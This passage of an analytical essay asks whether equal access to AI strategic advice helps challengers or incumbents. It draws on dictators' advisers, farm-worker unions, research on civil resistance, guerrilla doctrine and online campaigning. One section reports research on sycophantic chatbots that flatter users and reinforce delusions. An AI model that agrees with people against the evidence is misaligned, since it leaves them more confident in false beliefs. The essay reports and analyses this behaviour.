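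The problem can also get worse over time. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a later model in which repression makes a dictator safer in the short term but makes the consequences of losing power later more severe. The dictator then cares even more about loyalty, appoints less competent people, and becomes more likely to make a disastrous decision.

An AI adviser seems to free a dictator from having to choose between good advice and safety, because it can be highly competent without wanting to be the next ruler. This would remove one of the main weaknesses that opponents of dictators have exploited. The dictator's plans would be sound, but he would still need competent people to command the army and run the ministries.

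But the ministers may have an AI adviser too. In the example, the mediocre minister stays loyal only because he cannot judge a plot's chances. If he can ask a good forecaster how likely the government is to survive the year, he can act much more like the competent one. Equal access within a regime could therefore make every minister more dangerous to the ruler. A dictator would have a strong reason to keep the best models for personal use and to monitor what everyone else asked. That would make the ruler safer but leave the rest of the government badly advised. A ruler who relied on a foreign company's model would also have to wonder whose interests it served.

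### Advisers that agree too much

A competent adviser will not help a ruler if it says only what the ruler wants to hear. AI developers call this sycophancy, and recent research suggests it is a real problem in language models. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* describes chatbots that encouraged users' delusions and dismissed counterevidence. Marcus's *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt* discusses a Princeton study which found that flattering answers can make people more certain of a mistaken idea and keep them from finding a better one.

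A sycophantic chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational user into false beliefs. According to Arkeus' *Delusional Spiraling*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 simulations of conversations between a chatbot and ideal reasoners, who updated their beliefs exactly as probability theory recommends. When the chatbot agreed with them, they became more confident and said so, and it then agreed more strongly. Severe false beliefs were significantly more common even when the chatbot was sycophantic only 10% of the time.

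None of this research involved rulers. Many of the worst cases concern vulnerable people who spent weeks alone with a chatbot, while a president has a staff, intelligence agencies and other sources of information. But a dictator's staff may be just as eager to agree as a chatbot. AI should be compared with the human advisers a ruler already has, and a frightened minister can be more sycophantic than any chatbot. Developers can at least measure sycophancy in a model and try to reduce it by retraining, which nobody can do with a minister. A ruler who wants honest criticism can also ask a model for it in private without embarrassing anyone.

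Candid advice helps only if the ruler wants it. A ruler who dislikes a model's assessment that a war is going badly can rephrase the question or switch to a more agreeable model. Officials can also choose the model and write its instructions with the ruler's preferences in mind. A dictator who surrounds himself with flatterers will probably end up with an AI that flatters him too, and Yarhi-Milo's fear that AI will make leaders' assumptions look objective seems most justified in such cases.

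Wide access to advice would help to correct this in a democracy. Opposition politicians and journalists could put the same question to several models and publish the answers, and the government would have to explain why it disagreed. A dictator could ban people from publishing the answers. Wide access would therefore make open governments less prone to this kind of error than closed ones, and the opponents of open governments would lose more of their advantage than the opponents of closed ones.

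### How quickly a government can change course

There is little public evidence on how fast governments act on AI advice. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), which introduces a collection of research on AI and the decision to go to war, still discusses AI's growing influence on such decisions as a prospect. Political control may slow governments down. Since March 2022 China has required large platforms to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion, and Anastasopoulos and Lian note that a major update can lead to a security review. A government that treated its own strategic adviser the same way would get advice from an older model.

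The historical cases suggest that leaders' interests matter more than the speed of the advice. China kept its strict Covid controls for nearly three years. In November 2022, when the controls were also straining the economy, protests spread across the country, and the government didn't need a new adviser to know that lockdowns were unpopular. On December 7, it announced its most sweeping relaxation of the controls since the pandemic began.

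South Korea changed in a similar way during the Korean War. It was the weaker side when the North invaded in June 1950, but its experience shows what can make a government accept advice. Its army had received American training and equipment before the war and made poor use of them. After the invasion, President Syngman Rhee had more to fear from the North than from his own officers. He let the Americans take command of his army, and they went on to control its budgets and promotions and sent almost 3,000 advisers. By January 1953 South Korean units held 59% of the front line and inflicted half of the enemy's casualties. The Americans' close control deserves some of the credit, along with their advice, but Biddle thought neither would have achieved much without the change in Rhee's interests.

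If both sides have excellent advisers, weak actors should not expect to benefit from an opponent's ignorance for long. An army's slowness to reorganise could still help them for months or years, and a repressive government's poor knowledge of its own people could help them for as long as the repression lasts. The most durable opportunity is a government whose leaders fear reform more than they fear the rebels, but it lasts only while the rebels remain the smaller threat. As the rebels come closer to winning, the leaders have more reason to take the advice they have been ignoring, and the outcome may depend on how much time they have left. Rhee had time because American troops held the line while his army improved, whereas Maliki's army lost Mosul within days.

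## Whether strategy is what weak actors lack most

A strong actor that is slow to change gives its opponents time, but even an excellent plan for using that time may achieve little if those opponents mainly lack people, money or safety from arrest. The one shortage that limits success is called the binding constraint, and relieving any other shortage changes little.

The effect of giving both sides the same advice depends on whether strategy is what the weak side lacks most, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a side's success equals its strategy or its people, whichever is smaller. The weak side has a strategy of 2 and 6 people, and the strong side has a strategy of 6 and 10 people. Strategy limits both sides, so the result is 2 against 6. If an adviser raises both strategies to 10, the number of people becomes the limit and the result is 6 against 10. The weak side is still behind,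 but it has gone from a third of the strong side's success to three-fifths. If the weak side has only 2 people, the same advice leaves it at 2 while the strong side still rises to 10.

| Weak side's people | Result before advice | Result after advice | Weak side's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 against 6 | 6 against 10 | rises from 25% to 38% |
| 3.3 | 2 against 6 | 3.3 against 10 | stays at 25% |
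| 2 | 2 against 6 | 2 against 10 | falls from 25% to 17% |

Equal access to AI advice helps the weak side if it had been getting less out of its people than the strong side had. With 6 people, the weak side achieved a third of what they could have done, while the strong side achieved 60% of what its own people could have done. With only 2 people, the weak side was already achieving everything they could do.

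The example assumes that relative success decides the conflict. If the absolute gap decided it, the weak side with 6 people would gain nothing, because it trails by 4 both before and after the advice. The example also assumes that extra strategy is useless without extra people. If success were strategy multiplied by people, the weak side would gain in every row, because the advice makes its strategy five times as good and improves the strong side's by only two thirds. The result therefore depends partly on whether a shortage of people stops a good plan from working or only makes it work less well.

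### The farm workers and their richer rivals

The best-known argument that strategy can make up for a lack of resources is *Why David Sometimes Wins* (Ganz, 2009), which compares three organisations that were trying to unionise California's farm workers at the same time. One was a committee of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. Another was the Teamsters, then the largest union in the country, which already represented 50,000 workers in California's canneries and packing plants. Only the third succeeded. It was a small association with uncertain funding, led by Cesar Chavez, which later became the United Farm Workers (UFW).

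In 1965 the AFL-CIO committee authorised 800 grape workers to strike for higher wages. A week later Chavez's association brought out 2,000 more and began turning the strike into a civil rights struggle. It won support from churches and students and asked the public to boycott growers who hired strike-breakers. The next spring a group of strikers walked 300 miles to the state capital. A week before they arrived, a liquor company with 4,000 acres of grapes offered to settle, and the association won what Ganz calls the first real union contract in Californian farm labour. By July 1970 an international boycott had brought the whole table grape industry under contract.

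All three organisations worked in the same political climate, and nothing stopped the richer two from organising a consumer boycott. Ganz therefore looked for the difference in their leaders. The UFW's leaders were more committed to the cause and had ties to farm workers, churches, students and other unions, while their rivals knew little outside the union world. They also deliberated in ways that let them learn from experience, so they realised that farm workers needed a new kind of organisation. In Ganz's terms, the UFW had more strategic capacity. He also thought that the source of a group's money mattered. Leaders who depend on members' dues must find plans that their members will support, whereas leaders with outside funding can repeat the same mistakes for as long as the funding lasts.

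An AI adviser could tell a small union about past boycotts and help its leaders examine a plan from a grower's or a bishop's point of view. It would do less for their commitment, which Ganz thought came before the plan. In his reading of the Bible story, David decides to fight Goliath before he works out how. Strong actors would face the same difficulty. The Teamsters eventually tried to copy the UFW's strategy, but Ganz says they never understood it and could not reproduce the capacity behind it. That is encouraging for underdogs, but copying a rival's old plan is harder than using an adviser that keeps supplying new ones, so the Teamsters might have done better with an AI adviser.

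Ganz was not a neutral observer, since he sat on the UFW's executive board until he resigned in 1981, according to the biographical page *Marshall Ganz*. He also knew who had won before he tried to explain why, and winners' leaders tend to look more motivated in hindsight. He presented his theory as a framework for others to test and did not measure the effect of any one factor. Wells and Villarejo (2004) also found that the farm workers' strategic choices sometimes mattered more than the political climate, but they thanked Ganz for his help, so their account is not fully independent.

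The union's later decline also gives the theory some support. After 1977, when the UFW was at its peak, Chavez forced out long-serving leaders and made loyalty the main qualification for a job. Membership fell from 60,000 to around 5,000. The union had far more money and members in 1977 than in 1965, so a lack of resources cannot easily explain why the decline began.

Strategy may have mattered so much in the 1960s because another obstacle had just disappeared. Ganz describes three earlier periods, between 1901 and 1951, when a shortage of labour gave farm workers some bargaining power. Each time, a war gave the growers enough political support to suppress the organisers and bring in new immigrants, so a cleverer union might have lost too. By 1965 the government programme that supplied the growers with Mexican labourers had ended and the civil rights movement had made the public more sympathetic,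 so good strategy could achieve much more than before.

### Armed and unarmed campaigns

One comparison seems to show that many weak actors have chosen the wrong method. Erica Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) covers campaigns since 1900 that tried to overthrow a government or win territorial independence. Of the 565 that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. A campaign counted as a success if it brought about its goal within a year of its peak.

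Chenoweth's explanation is that civil resistance (unarmed collective action such as protests and strikes) attracts more people, and more kinds of people, than armed struggle. A large and varied movement is more likely to have links to the soldiers, officials and business owners a government depends on. Some of these people may then change sides, as Serbian security forces did in 2000 when they refused to fire on demonstrators.

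Nearly half of the 628 campaigns in Chenoweth's count, which includes unfinished ones, were violent. If those had succeeded as often as the nonviolent ones, the overall success rate would have been 51% instead of about 39%. A gain of 12 percentage points from a single piece of advice would be impressive, and it would fit the finding that the two sides used opposite approaches in only about one war in eight. Both figures could mean that weak actors often overlook their best option.

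As with guerrilla war, though, the choice of method depends on circumstances. A few hundred people in the mountains cannot fill the streets the way a movement with millions of supporters can. Suppose popular movements win 70% of the time and unpopular ones 10%, whatever method they use. If two thirds of nonviolent campaigns were popular and only a quarter of violent ones were, their success rates would be 50% and 25%. Those rates would nearly match Chenoweth's, even though the method had no effect.

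Chenoweth replies that nonviolent campaigns still do better after allowing for the type of government, its use of repression and its military strength. These controls are useful, but they do not measure how much support a movement had before it chose its method, and popular movements may be more likely to choose protest. Counting supporters during the campaign does not solve this problem, because the protest may have attracted some of them.

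East Timor is a better test in one respect, because the same people tried both methods against the same opponent. By 1980 Indonesia's army had nearly destroyed the Timorese armed resistance. A youth movement later led a campaign of protests, and Indonesian troops left in 1999. *External Support for Nonviolent Action*, a review of research by Jackson, Pinckney and Rivers for the United States Institute of Peace, cites evidence that solidarity from abroad was important in starting the protests. Indonesia had also suffered an economic collapse and lost its dictator in 1998. The change of method probably helped, but the Timorese might not have won with it ten years earlier.

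Other researchers dispute the figures themselves. *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), by Alexei Anisin, added nineteenth-century campaigns and others that earlier lists had left out, and put the nonviolent success rate at 48%, close to Chenoweth's figure. Anisin's objection to the categories is more serious. Many movements that carry no weapons still riot or fight back when attacked, and he argued that nonviolence looks less successful once these movements are considered separately. Chenoweth acknowledges that about 40% of the nonviolent campaigns had a violent fringe, but found that such fringes tend to make success less likely. *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, a reply by scholars in the field, accepted some of Anisin's points and rejected others.

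The definition of success also matters. *Dilemma Actions Boost Nonviolent Campaign Success* (2022) reports that fewer than 40% of nonviolent mass campaigns fully succeeded. In the older data that much of this research uses, modest changes to the list of cases or the controls can make the advantage of nonviolence statistically insignificant. This doesn't show that violence works better, but it does mean that nobody knows how much of the 25-point gap comes from the method.

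If half of the gap in success rates between nonviolent and violent campaigns is due to the choice of method, a complete switch to nonviolent methods would have raised the overall success rate by about 6 percentage points. An AI adviser could add less than that today, because nonviolent campaigns have become the more common kind over the past fifty years and several organisations already teach their methods to anyone interested. Success rates have nevertheless fallen since 2010, so knowing which broad method to use is evidently not enough.

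### What training does for activists

Training is the closest thing in the historical record to giving weak actors strategic advice. In *The Role of External Support in Nonviolent Campaigns*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2021) collected 25,265 publicly reported cases of foreign support connected with nonviolent campaigns, mostly from 2000 to 2013, and compared the support with what happened in 68 campaigns. Financial aid made up 82% of the cases and training only 0.4% (109 cases).

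Training was the only kind of support that had consistently good results. Campaigns whose activists had received more training in the previous five years drew more participants, suffered fewer deaths and were less likely to have a violent fringe. Members of the security forces were also more likely to defect. Campaigns that received training at their height were more likely to succeed. Money given directly to movements had few consistent effects. The only statistically significant one was that movements that received more money had fewer participants.

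This evidence that weak actors lack know-how more than cash is weaker than it first appears, because foreign trainers may prefer movements that already look likely to win. Chenoweth and Stephan raised this possibility but thought it could not be the whole explanation, because training before a campaign was also associated with better results. Their answer is only partly convincing, since trainers can often tell years ahead which countries have lively student groups and unions, and the comparisons for early training did not control for such differences. The figures also leave out unreported training, which must be common in countries where attending a course can lead to arrest.

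Jackson and colleagues were more cautious. They found the research on outside support "rife with gaps", and only two of the studies they examined used experiments. The case studies suggest that training can help activists mobilise, but there is little systematic evidence on how people use it afterwards. Wilmot (2020), who has trained activists in many countries, wrote that training sometimes fails to have the intended effect.

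It is also unclear which part of the training works. Egyptian activists told Chenoweth and Stephan that workshops led by Serbians, Ukrainians and South Africans had taught them about coalitions, repression and the range of tactics available. An AI adviser could teach all of this, but Chenoweth and Stephan thought that the relationships people formed at such events might matter even more than the skills. Trainers seem to agree. The Nonviolent Action Trainers Network's *Trainer Research Summary* (2025) reports that they consider longer, in-person courses best for building trust and resilience. If thirty organisers from rival towns each ask a chatbot the same questions, they may get a plan but miss the contacts they would have made by spending a week together.

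### Shortages that a plan does not fill

Sudan had two uprisings against its ruler, Omar al-Bashir, within a decade. The protests of 2011–13 failed. One activist told Chenoweth and Stephan that the protesters had "tried to copy the Arab Spring" without a long-term strategy and lacked enough organised collective strength to face a brutal government. The second uprising began in December 2018 and brought together professionals, unions, women's groups and opposition parties. After mass demonstrations, a sit-in and a general strike, the army removed Bashir in April 2019.

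An AI adviser could have warned Sudan's first movement against copying Egypt, but it could not have supplied the skills, personal ties and places for citizens to meet that the second movement had spent years building. *Sowing the Seeds of Nonviolent Action in Sudan* (Marovic and Hayder, 2022) traces the success of 2019 to that work. A sharp rise in the price of bread also helped. The victory did not last, because the army seized power again in 2021.

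A weak actor may lack a strategy because it lacks something else, such as trust among its members. In Belarus, where the secret police had infiltrated the opposition, activists partly blamed mistrust among themselves for their failure to agree on a coherent strategy. Each faction might have had a good plan, but the factions did not trust one another enough to choose one and keep to it. The absence of a common plan therefore did not mean that the opposition needed a better strategist.

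A lack of safety can be the main obstacle where repression is severe. In 2012 a newspaper allied with Bashir published the names of Sudanese groups that had received American grants. The government closed several of the groups, and many activists fled abroad. In East Germany, the Lutheran Church gave opponents of the government somewhere to meet, and Jackson and colleagues credit those meetings with creating the networks behind the 1989 demonstrations. An adviser could recommend such a refuge only if one existed.

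Money seems less important than these other needs, at least for protest movements. Otpor, the youth movement that opposed Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, had built its organisation before foreign money arrived. Small, flexible grants then helped its members do more.

### Whether advice can relieve other shortages

The example treats strategy and people as separate, but part of strategy is working out how to get more people, so even a modest effect on recruitment could change the result. The weak side with 2 people lost ground after both sides received advice. If the advice also helped it recruit 2 more, the result would be 4 against 10, and its share of the total would rise from 25% to 29%.

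Strategy can also make existing resources more powerful. Ganz's example is the 1955 bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama. Most of the passengers were Black, and the bus company depended on their fares. A single fare bought only a ride, but withholding their fares together gave the passengers power they hadn't had before. The boycott worked, however, because they trusted one another enough to keep walking to work.

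*AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) reports on a Harvard workshop where organisers, researchers and technologists discussed what AI could do for such movements. The participants thought it could teach the history of civil resistance, rehearse an opponent's likely responses and summarise what people told canvassers. Some had used chatbots to contact supporters and follow up on their promises to take part. To their surprise, many people responded well even when they knew they were talking to a machine, perhaps because it responded to what they had said.

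These accounts come from people who chose to try the tools, and nobody at the workshop had measured whether the tools increased turnout. Any effect may also fade once every party, charity and shop uses the same kind of chatbot. Strong actors can use chatbots too, but a government that already has an army and a civil service may gain less from extra volunteers than a movement with a few hundred members.

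The participants agreed that AI could not replace personal relationships, and some feared that it might weaken them. Newcomers often learn to organise by doing dull jobs such as keeping lists and making calls. If software does those jobs, a movement saves time but may train fewer leaders. Ganz's work suggests that a leadership team may also argue less with its own members if it gets its plans from an adviser. In his account, those arguments helped the UFW learn.

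Advice is therefore likely to relieve some shortages much more than others. It should help a movement find sympathisers, write to them, raise money from members and spot a compromise that two factions could accept. It will help less with trust, because people judge whether others are reliable largely by how they act when there is a risk to themselves. It can do least about a police force that arrests anyone who organises. It can help somewhat with defections, since an adviser might identify which officials have doubts, but those officials will usually wait to defect until the movement looks large enough to protect them.

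### When equal advice favours the challenger

Equal access to strategic advice should help a challenger more than the government or company it opposes if the challenger has a lot of support that it is not using. For example, opposition parties that most voters prefer may lose because they compete with each other for the same seats, and a union with thousands of members may not know how to put pressure on an employer. A small group with a sound plan but few followers does not have this kind of unused support.

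The challenger's plan should also work even when the opponent sees it coming. The bus company in Montgomery knew about the boycott from the first morning, but even a brilliant adviser could not have replaced the passengers it lost. Strikes by workers whom nobody can quickly replace are effective for the same reason. But a plan that depends on surprising the police loses much of its value once they have a good adviser.

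The effect of advice also depends on what holds the strong side back. If its leaders refuse reforms that would reduce their power, as El Salvador's ruling families did, advice will not improve their strategy much, and the challenger's may be the only one that gets better. If the strong side has simply been clumsy, it may gain more from advice than the challenger does.

Clumsy governments also drive people to join their opponents. Chenoweth observes that attacks on unarmed protesters often bring larger crowds into the streets. A well-advised government might leave the protesters alone, or divide them with a small concession. In the example, advice to both sides improved the weak side's position from 2 against 6 to 6 against 10. If 3 of those 6 people had joined only because the government shot at demonstrators, and it stopped doing so, the weak side would have 3 against 10, slightly worse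 than where it started. A challenger is therefore much stronger if its supporters have a lasting grievance, such as low wages, than if they joined in anger at the government's latest mistake.

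## Earlier cases in which both sides studied the same methods

Long before AI, governments could learn not to provoke larger crowds, because activists and scholars published what they knew. Generals could read Mao on guerrilla war, police chiefs could read handbooks on nonviolent protest, and large parties could copy the websites of small ones. Published doctrine is a weak form of symmetric advice. Both sides can consult the same text, but neither can ask it questions or get advice fitted to its own situation. Guerrilla war, civil resistance and online campaigning all spread this way, and their records give some idea of which side gains.

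### Guerrilla war

Mao Zedong set out his model in *On Protracted War* (1938), a series of lectures about resisting Japan. The weak side first gives up territory while guerrillas wear the enemy down. A long stalemate follows, and finally the weak side counter-attacks with a regular army. Throughout, political work in the villages keeps the peasants on the guerrillas' side. After Mao's victory in 1949, insurgents in Asia, Africa and Latin America studied the model, and the Vietnamese communists adapted it with great success.

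Che Guevara's *Guerrilla Warfare* (1960), based on the Cuban revolution, argued that rebels did not have to wait for the conditions for revolution, because a small band of fighters could create them. The same book warned that this would not work against a government that had won some kind of popular vote and kept up an appearance of legality. Guevara ignored the warning when he went to Bolivia in 1966. The president had just won an election, and many peasants had received land after the revolution of 1952. Guevara's band of about fifty studied Quechua, but the local people spoke Guaraní. The Bolivian Communist Party refused to support them, and the peasants did not join. In October 1967 an American-trained Bolivian battalion captured Guevara, and a soldier shot him the next day.

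Governments read the same texts. French officers who had been prisoners in Indochina came home with an interest in Mao and developed their own doctrine, which they used in Algeria. David Galula, a French officer who had watched the Chinese civil war, wrote *Counterinsurgency Warfare* (1964), and the American army and marines drew heavily on it for their 2006 manual. Under the manual, soldiers were to live among the population and protect it. Violence in Iraq fell sharply soon afterwards, but more American troops had arrived and many Sunni tribes had changed sides at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much the manual contributed.

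The effect of Mao's doctrine is also hard to find in the overall record. In Arreguín-Toft's figures, weak actors' share of victories had been rising since the nineteenth century, long before insurgents outside China read Mao, though it was highest after 1950, which fits the idea that the doctrine helped them. Lyall and Wilson found that governments began losing more often to guerrillas after the First World War, about two decades before Mao's lectures. Guerrilla wars became much less common when the superpowers stopped paying for insurgencies, although Mao's writings were as easy to find as ever. The doctrine probably helped movements that already had peasant support and a foreign patron, but it did little for Guevara in Bolivia, where he had Cuba's backing but not the peasants'.

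### The rise and decline of civil resistance

Unarmed movements had their own standard texts. The American political scientist Gene Sharp listed 198 methods of nonviolent action in 1973, and his short 1993 handbook, *From Dictatorship to Democracy*, was translated into dozens of languages. Sharp argued that every government depends on people's routine cooperation. *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion* (Cebul, 2025) illustrates the theory with a strike against an employer that backs politicians involved in human rights abuses. The strike makes that backing expensive and may also win public sympathy. If enough businesses, churches, officials and soldiers withdraw their support, the government has to give way.

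CANVAS, a training group founded by veterans of Serbia's Otpor movement, took these ideas further when it worked with Venezuelan students in 2007. According to CANVAS's *Venezuela's Struggle for Democracy*, the students' protests helped block President Hugo Chávez's proposed constitutional changes, which would have abolished presidential term limits. CANVAS is describing its own work, and the success was brief. Chávez won a second referendum on term limits in 2009 and another election in 2012.

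The wider record is similar. Chenoweth found that 65% of nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence succeeded in the 1990s, but less than 34% did after 2010. The movements also changed.

| Decade | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Average peak participation, as a share of the population | Nonviolent campaigns with a violent fringe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | over 40% | 2% | 30–35% |
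| 1990s | 65% | 2.7% | 30–35% |
| 2010s | under 34% | 1.3% | over 50% |

Violent campaigns did even worse, with only 8% succeeding after 2010. Arreguín-Toft found that weak actors were winning more wars, but he counted a stalemate as a failure for the strong side, while Chenoweth counts a success only when the rebels get what they fought for.

### Did governments learn?

One explanation for the decline is that governments studied the same uprisings as the activists. Peace Science Digest's *Nonviolent Resistance and Government Repression*, a summary of an article that Chenoweth published in 2017, lists the methods of "smart" repression. Governments pay off their inner circle, punish defectors in public, plant provocateurs in the crowd, burden civic groups with paperwork and blame foreigners. They used some form of lethal violence against 92% of nonviolent campaigns after 2007, up from 80%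 before, although mass killings became rarer.

Rulers also copy one another. Cebul notes that President Rafael Correa of Ecuador used a constituent assembly to bypass the legislature, as Chávez had done, and that many countries have adopted versions of Russia's 2012 law on "foreign agents". Protesters in Georgia forced their government to withdraw such a bill in 2023, but it passed one the next year despite new protests.

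Chenoweth accepted in 2020 that governments might be learning but thought that changes in the movements explained more. Observers tend to call a government unshakeable until it falls and then say that it was weak all along, so its strength is a poor explanation for a movement's failure. Movements, however, had visibly become smaller. They relied too much on street demonstrations, which are easier to organise than a general strike but do less damage to a government. They could use social media to fill a square within days, but often had no organisation that could negotiate or plan the next step. More movements than before also had a violent fringe, which gives a government an excuse for repression.

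These two explanations are hard to separate because a government can cause each of the changes Chenoweth describes. Infiltrators can start the violence, and arrests can remove the people who would have organised a strike. Paperwork and surveillance can keep a movement small without gunfire. Cebul argues that this preventive repression is particularly damaging because soldiers and police usually change sides in response to mass protests, and it keeps those protests from happening.

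Chenoweth has since given governments a larger role. *Can nonviolent resistance survive COVID-19?* (Chenoweth, 2022) reported the lowest success rates in more than a century and described a set of authoritarian methods that had become standard over the previous 15 years. *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, 2025) attributed the decline at least partly to governments' control of new technology. At a Harvard meeting, 36 activists, scholars and donors from 21 countries similarly concluded that movements had kept using tactics whose weak points autocrats had learned to exploit, according to the Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization*. Their experience is valuable, but people on the losing side may misjudge why they lost.

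### Did weaker movements start trying?

Much of the decline could have happened even if no government learned anything. Chenoweth counted 60 new nonviolent campaigns in 2000–09 and 96 in 2010–19. Invented success rates can illustrate the effect. If half of the first 60 campaigns succeeded, and the next decade had 60 similar campaigns with the same success rate plus 36 much weaker ones with a 10% success rate, the overall rate would fall from 50% to 35%. Victories would still rise from 30 to about 34. Average participation would also fall if the additional campaigns were small.

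Published doctrine could easily have this effect, by encouraging groups with few supporters to try a method that had worked for groups with many. According to the summary of Chenoweth's 2017 article, many of the newer groups may also lack skill. Some of the increase may not be real, because, as Chenoweth points out, the internet has made it easier to learn about events that once went unreported. If small, failed campaigns from earlier decades are missing from the records, the old success rates are too high.

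The poor results of violent campaigns are harder to explain in this way, because those campaigns became less common. A common cause, such as more capable governments, may have weakened both kinds of movement. But violent campaigns have been losing effectiveness since the 1970s, long before civil resistance became less effective, and they lost much of their foreign funding when the Cold War ended. Rebels who still choose violence may also have the fewest supporters. The comparison therefore makes it more likely that governments improved, but it does not show that they did so by studying protest.

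### Testing the explanations

Holmberg (2023), in *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts*, tested some of these ideas on data about nonviolent campaigns from 1945 to 2013, with a separate entry for each year of a campaign.

| | 1945–99 | 2000–13 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of participants | 581,000 | 155,000 |
| Social divisions that the movement crossed, out of nine | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| Campaign-years with defections from the security forces | 25% | 14% |
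| Campaign-years with nonviolent discipline | 79% | 86% |

The first two rows support Chenoweth, since later movements were much smaller and drew on fewer parts of society. The last row appears to contradict the claim about violent fringes, and Holmberg reads it that way, but the two researchers measured different things. Chenoweth counted movements that had a violent fringe, while Holmberg counted a movement as disciplined if it had no violent fringe or clearly rejected the one it had. Both could be right if more movements had violent fringes and more of those movements condemned the violence.

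Holmberg also found that before 2000, the odds of success were about ten times higher when members of the security forces defected. After 2000, defections had no clear effect. The number of participants mattered most, and the odds of success more than doubled each time participation doubled. Holmberg concluded that later movements failed because they were smaller and persuaded fewer soldiers and police to defect.

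This graduate student's study has a small sample, with only 84 campaign-years in the later period. By one estimate, a popular backlash against repression multiplied the odds of success by more than 10,000, which Holmberg also found hard to believe. The data stop in 2013, so they miss most of the decade with the worst results. However, *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, a paper that introduced the dataset, reports that success rates had been falling since 2001, so part of the decline was already visible.

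The study does not measure what governments knew or did to prevent protest, so it can't show whether they learned. Smaller crowds would lead to fewer defections, but so would paying officers better or watching them more closely. A good test would need the date when each government adopted a method such as a foreign-agent law. It would then compare movements before and after that date with movements in similar countries that had not adopted the method.

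*How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) re-examined the best-known statistical study of these campaigns and found that it had misreported some results in ways that favoured civil resistance. This criticism concerns the comparison between civil resistance and violence, so it does not refute the decline over time, but independent researchers should check the decline too.

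### The record up to 2026

Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, reports a much lower success rate than just under 34%. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* page says that about 90% of mass movements for democracy have failed since 2010. It does not explain how the Lab counted, but the two figures cover different things. The 34% figure covers campaigns up to 2019, whether or not they sought democracy, and counts them as successful if they removed the government or won independence, regardless of what came afterwards.

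Egypt shows how much the definition could matter. Protesters forced out President Hosni Mubarak in 2011, but the army took power again in 2013, so the uprising succeeded if the goal was to remove him and failed if the goal was a lasting democracy. So the 90% does not mean that the success rate has fallen from 34% to 10% since 2019.

The youth-led protests of 2025 did better than that figure suggests. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) discusses nine countries that had such protests, and leaders fell in three of them, Nepal, Madagascar and Peru. A third is close to the rate for the 2010s, but the nine countries are not a proper sample. Movements that topple a government attract more attention, and some of the others had smaller aims. Moroccan protesters, for example, asked for better hospitals and schools and did not try to abolish the monarchy.

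There is some reason to expect youth-led movements to do well. Among 199 nonviolent campaigns between 1990 and 2020, 56% of those in which young people made up most of the front line succeeded, compared with 35% of the rest. But campaigns with a moderate share of young people did slightly worse than those with a small share. Young protesters also tend to face harsher repression.

These movements learned from one another quickly. Protesters in Indonesia, the Philippines and Nepal took inspiration from uprisings in Sri Lanka in 2022 and Bangladesh in 2024, and a pirate flag from a Japanese comic appeared at protests from Madagascar to Peru. Most of the movements had no recognised leaders and several turned violent, weaknesses that Chenoweth had described in 2020. In Nepal, rioters overtook a peaceful march, and a crowd burned down the parliament building the next day.

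Governments did not always act as if they had learned, either. Scholars had been publishing evidence for years that killing protesters often backfires. In July 2024 the government of Bangladesh killed hundreds of them anyway, and the outrage forced the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, to flee the country the following month. Other governments also used force, and a crackdown in Tanzania in late 2025 left more than a thousand people dead.

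Removing a leader has also proved easier than changing how a country is run. In Madagascar, where CIVICUS's *2026 State of Civil Society Report* (2026) lists electricity and water cuts among the causes of the protests, the army took power. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, observed that corrupt elites in all three countries were trying to re-establish themselves. In Hungary, by contrast, Péter Magyar, the main challenger to Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, drew on the protest mood, which helped his party win the April 2026 election, according to the European Democracy Hub's *The 2025 Surge in Global Protests Is Continuing in 2026* (2026). A count of protest campaigns might miss this victory because it came through an election.

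### Online campaigning

Election campaigns are a non-military case in which both sides had the same tools. In the 1990s some researchers expected the internet to equalise politics, because a small party that could not afford television advertising could afford a website. Michael Margolis and David Resnick argued the opposite in *Politics as Usual* (2000). They expected normalisation, in which the parties that already had money, staff and fame would also dominate online.

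Most later studies have supported normalisation, at least as a description of who campaigns best online. Karolina Koc-Michalska, Darren Lilleker and colleagues compared parties in France, Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom in *The normalization of online campaigning in the web.2.0 era* (2016). Parties with the most resources tended to run the most elaborate online campaigns. Parties that used interactive features most also won more votes, which suggests that the features helped, although popular parties may simply have more volunteers to run them.

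Some outsiders have gained a great deal. Italy's Five Star Movement, which grew out of a comedian's blog, won about a quarter of the vote in 2013, four years after it was founded. Zohran Mamdani was little known when he began his campaign for mayor of New York, and Chenoweth and Cebul credit his 2025 victory partly to young voters he reached online. But such successes do not always last. Germany's Pirate Party won 8.9% in Berlin's state election in 2011 and only 2.2% in the national election two years later.

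Larger campaigns can also adopt an outsider's invention. Howard Dean used the internet to raise money from small donors in his unsuccessful bid for the 2004 Democratic presidential nomination. Barack Obama raised about half a billion dollars online in 2008 and heavily outspent his Republican opponent. Obama had begun as the underdog against Hillary Clinton, so the method helped him as a challenger before it helped him as the favourite.

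Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A study that counts social network accounts will find more equality than one that counts votes. Access has become more equal because almost any party can open an account, but attracting an audience takes skill or fame, and turning that audience into votes takes local volunteers and a message that people like.

The internet's effect on protest followed a similar course. It suddenly let activists reach millions of strangers, and Cebul writes that autocrats were unprepared at first. The autocrats later used the same networks for surveillance and propaganda, or shut them down.

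Governments also control the data, an advantage that activists cannot copy. Chenoweth reports that Russian activists used an AI system to search video from polling stations in the 2018 presidential election. It counted the people who entered, voted and left, and picked out suspicious movements near the ballot boxes, which helped the activists identify likely fraud. The government responded by no longer releasing the video, which did not require a better algorithm.

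### How a tailored adviser differs from a book

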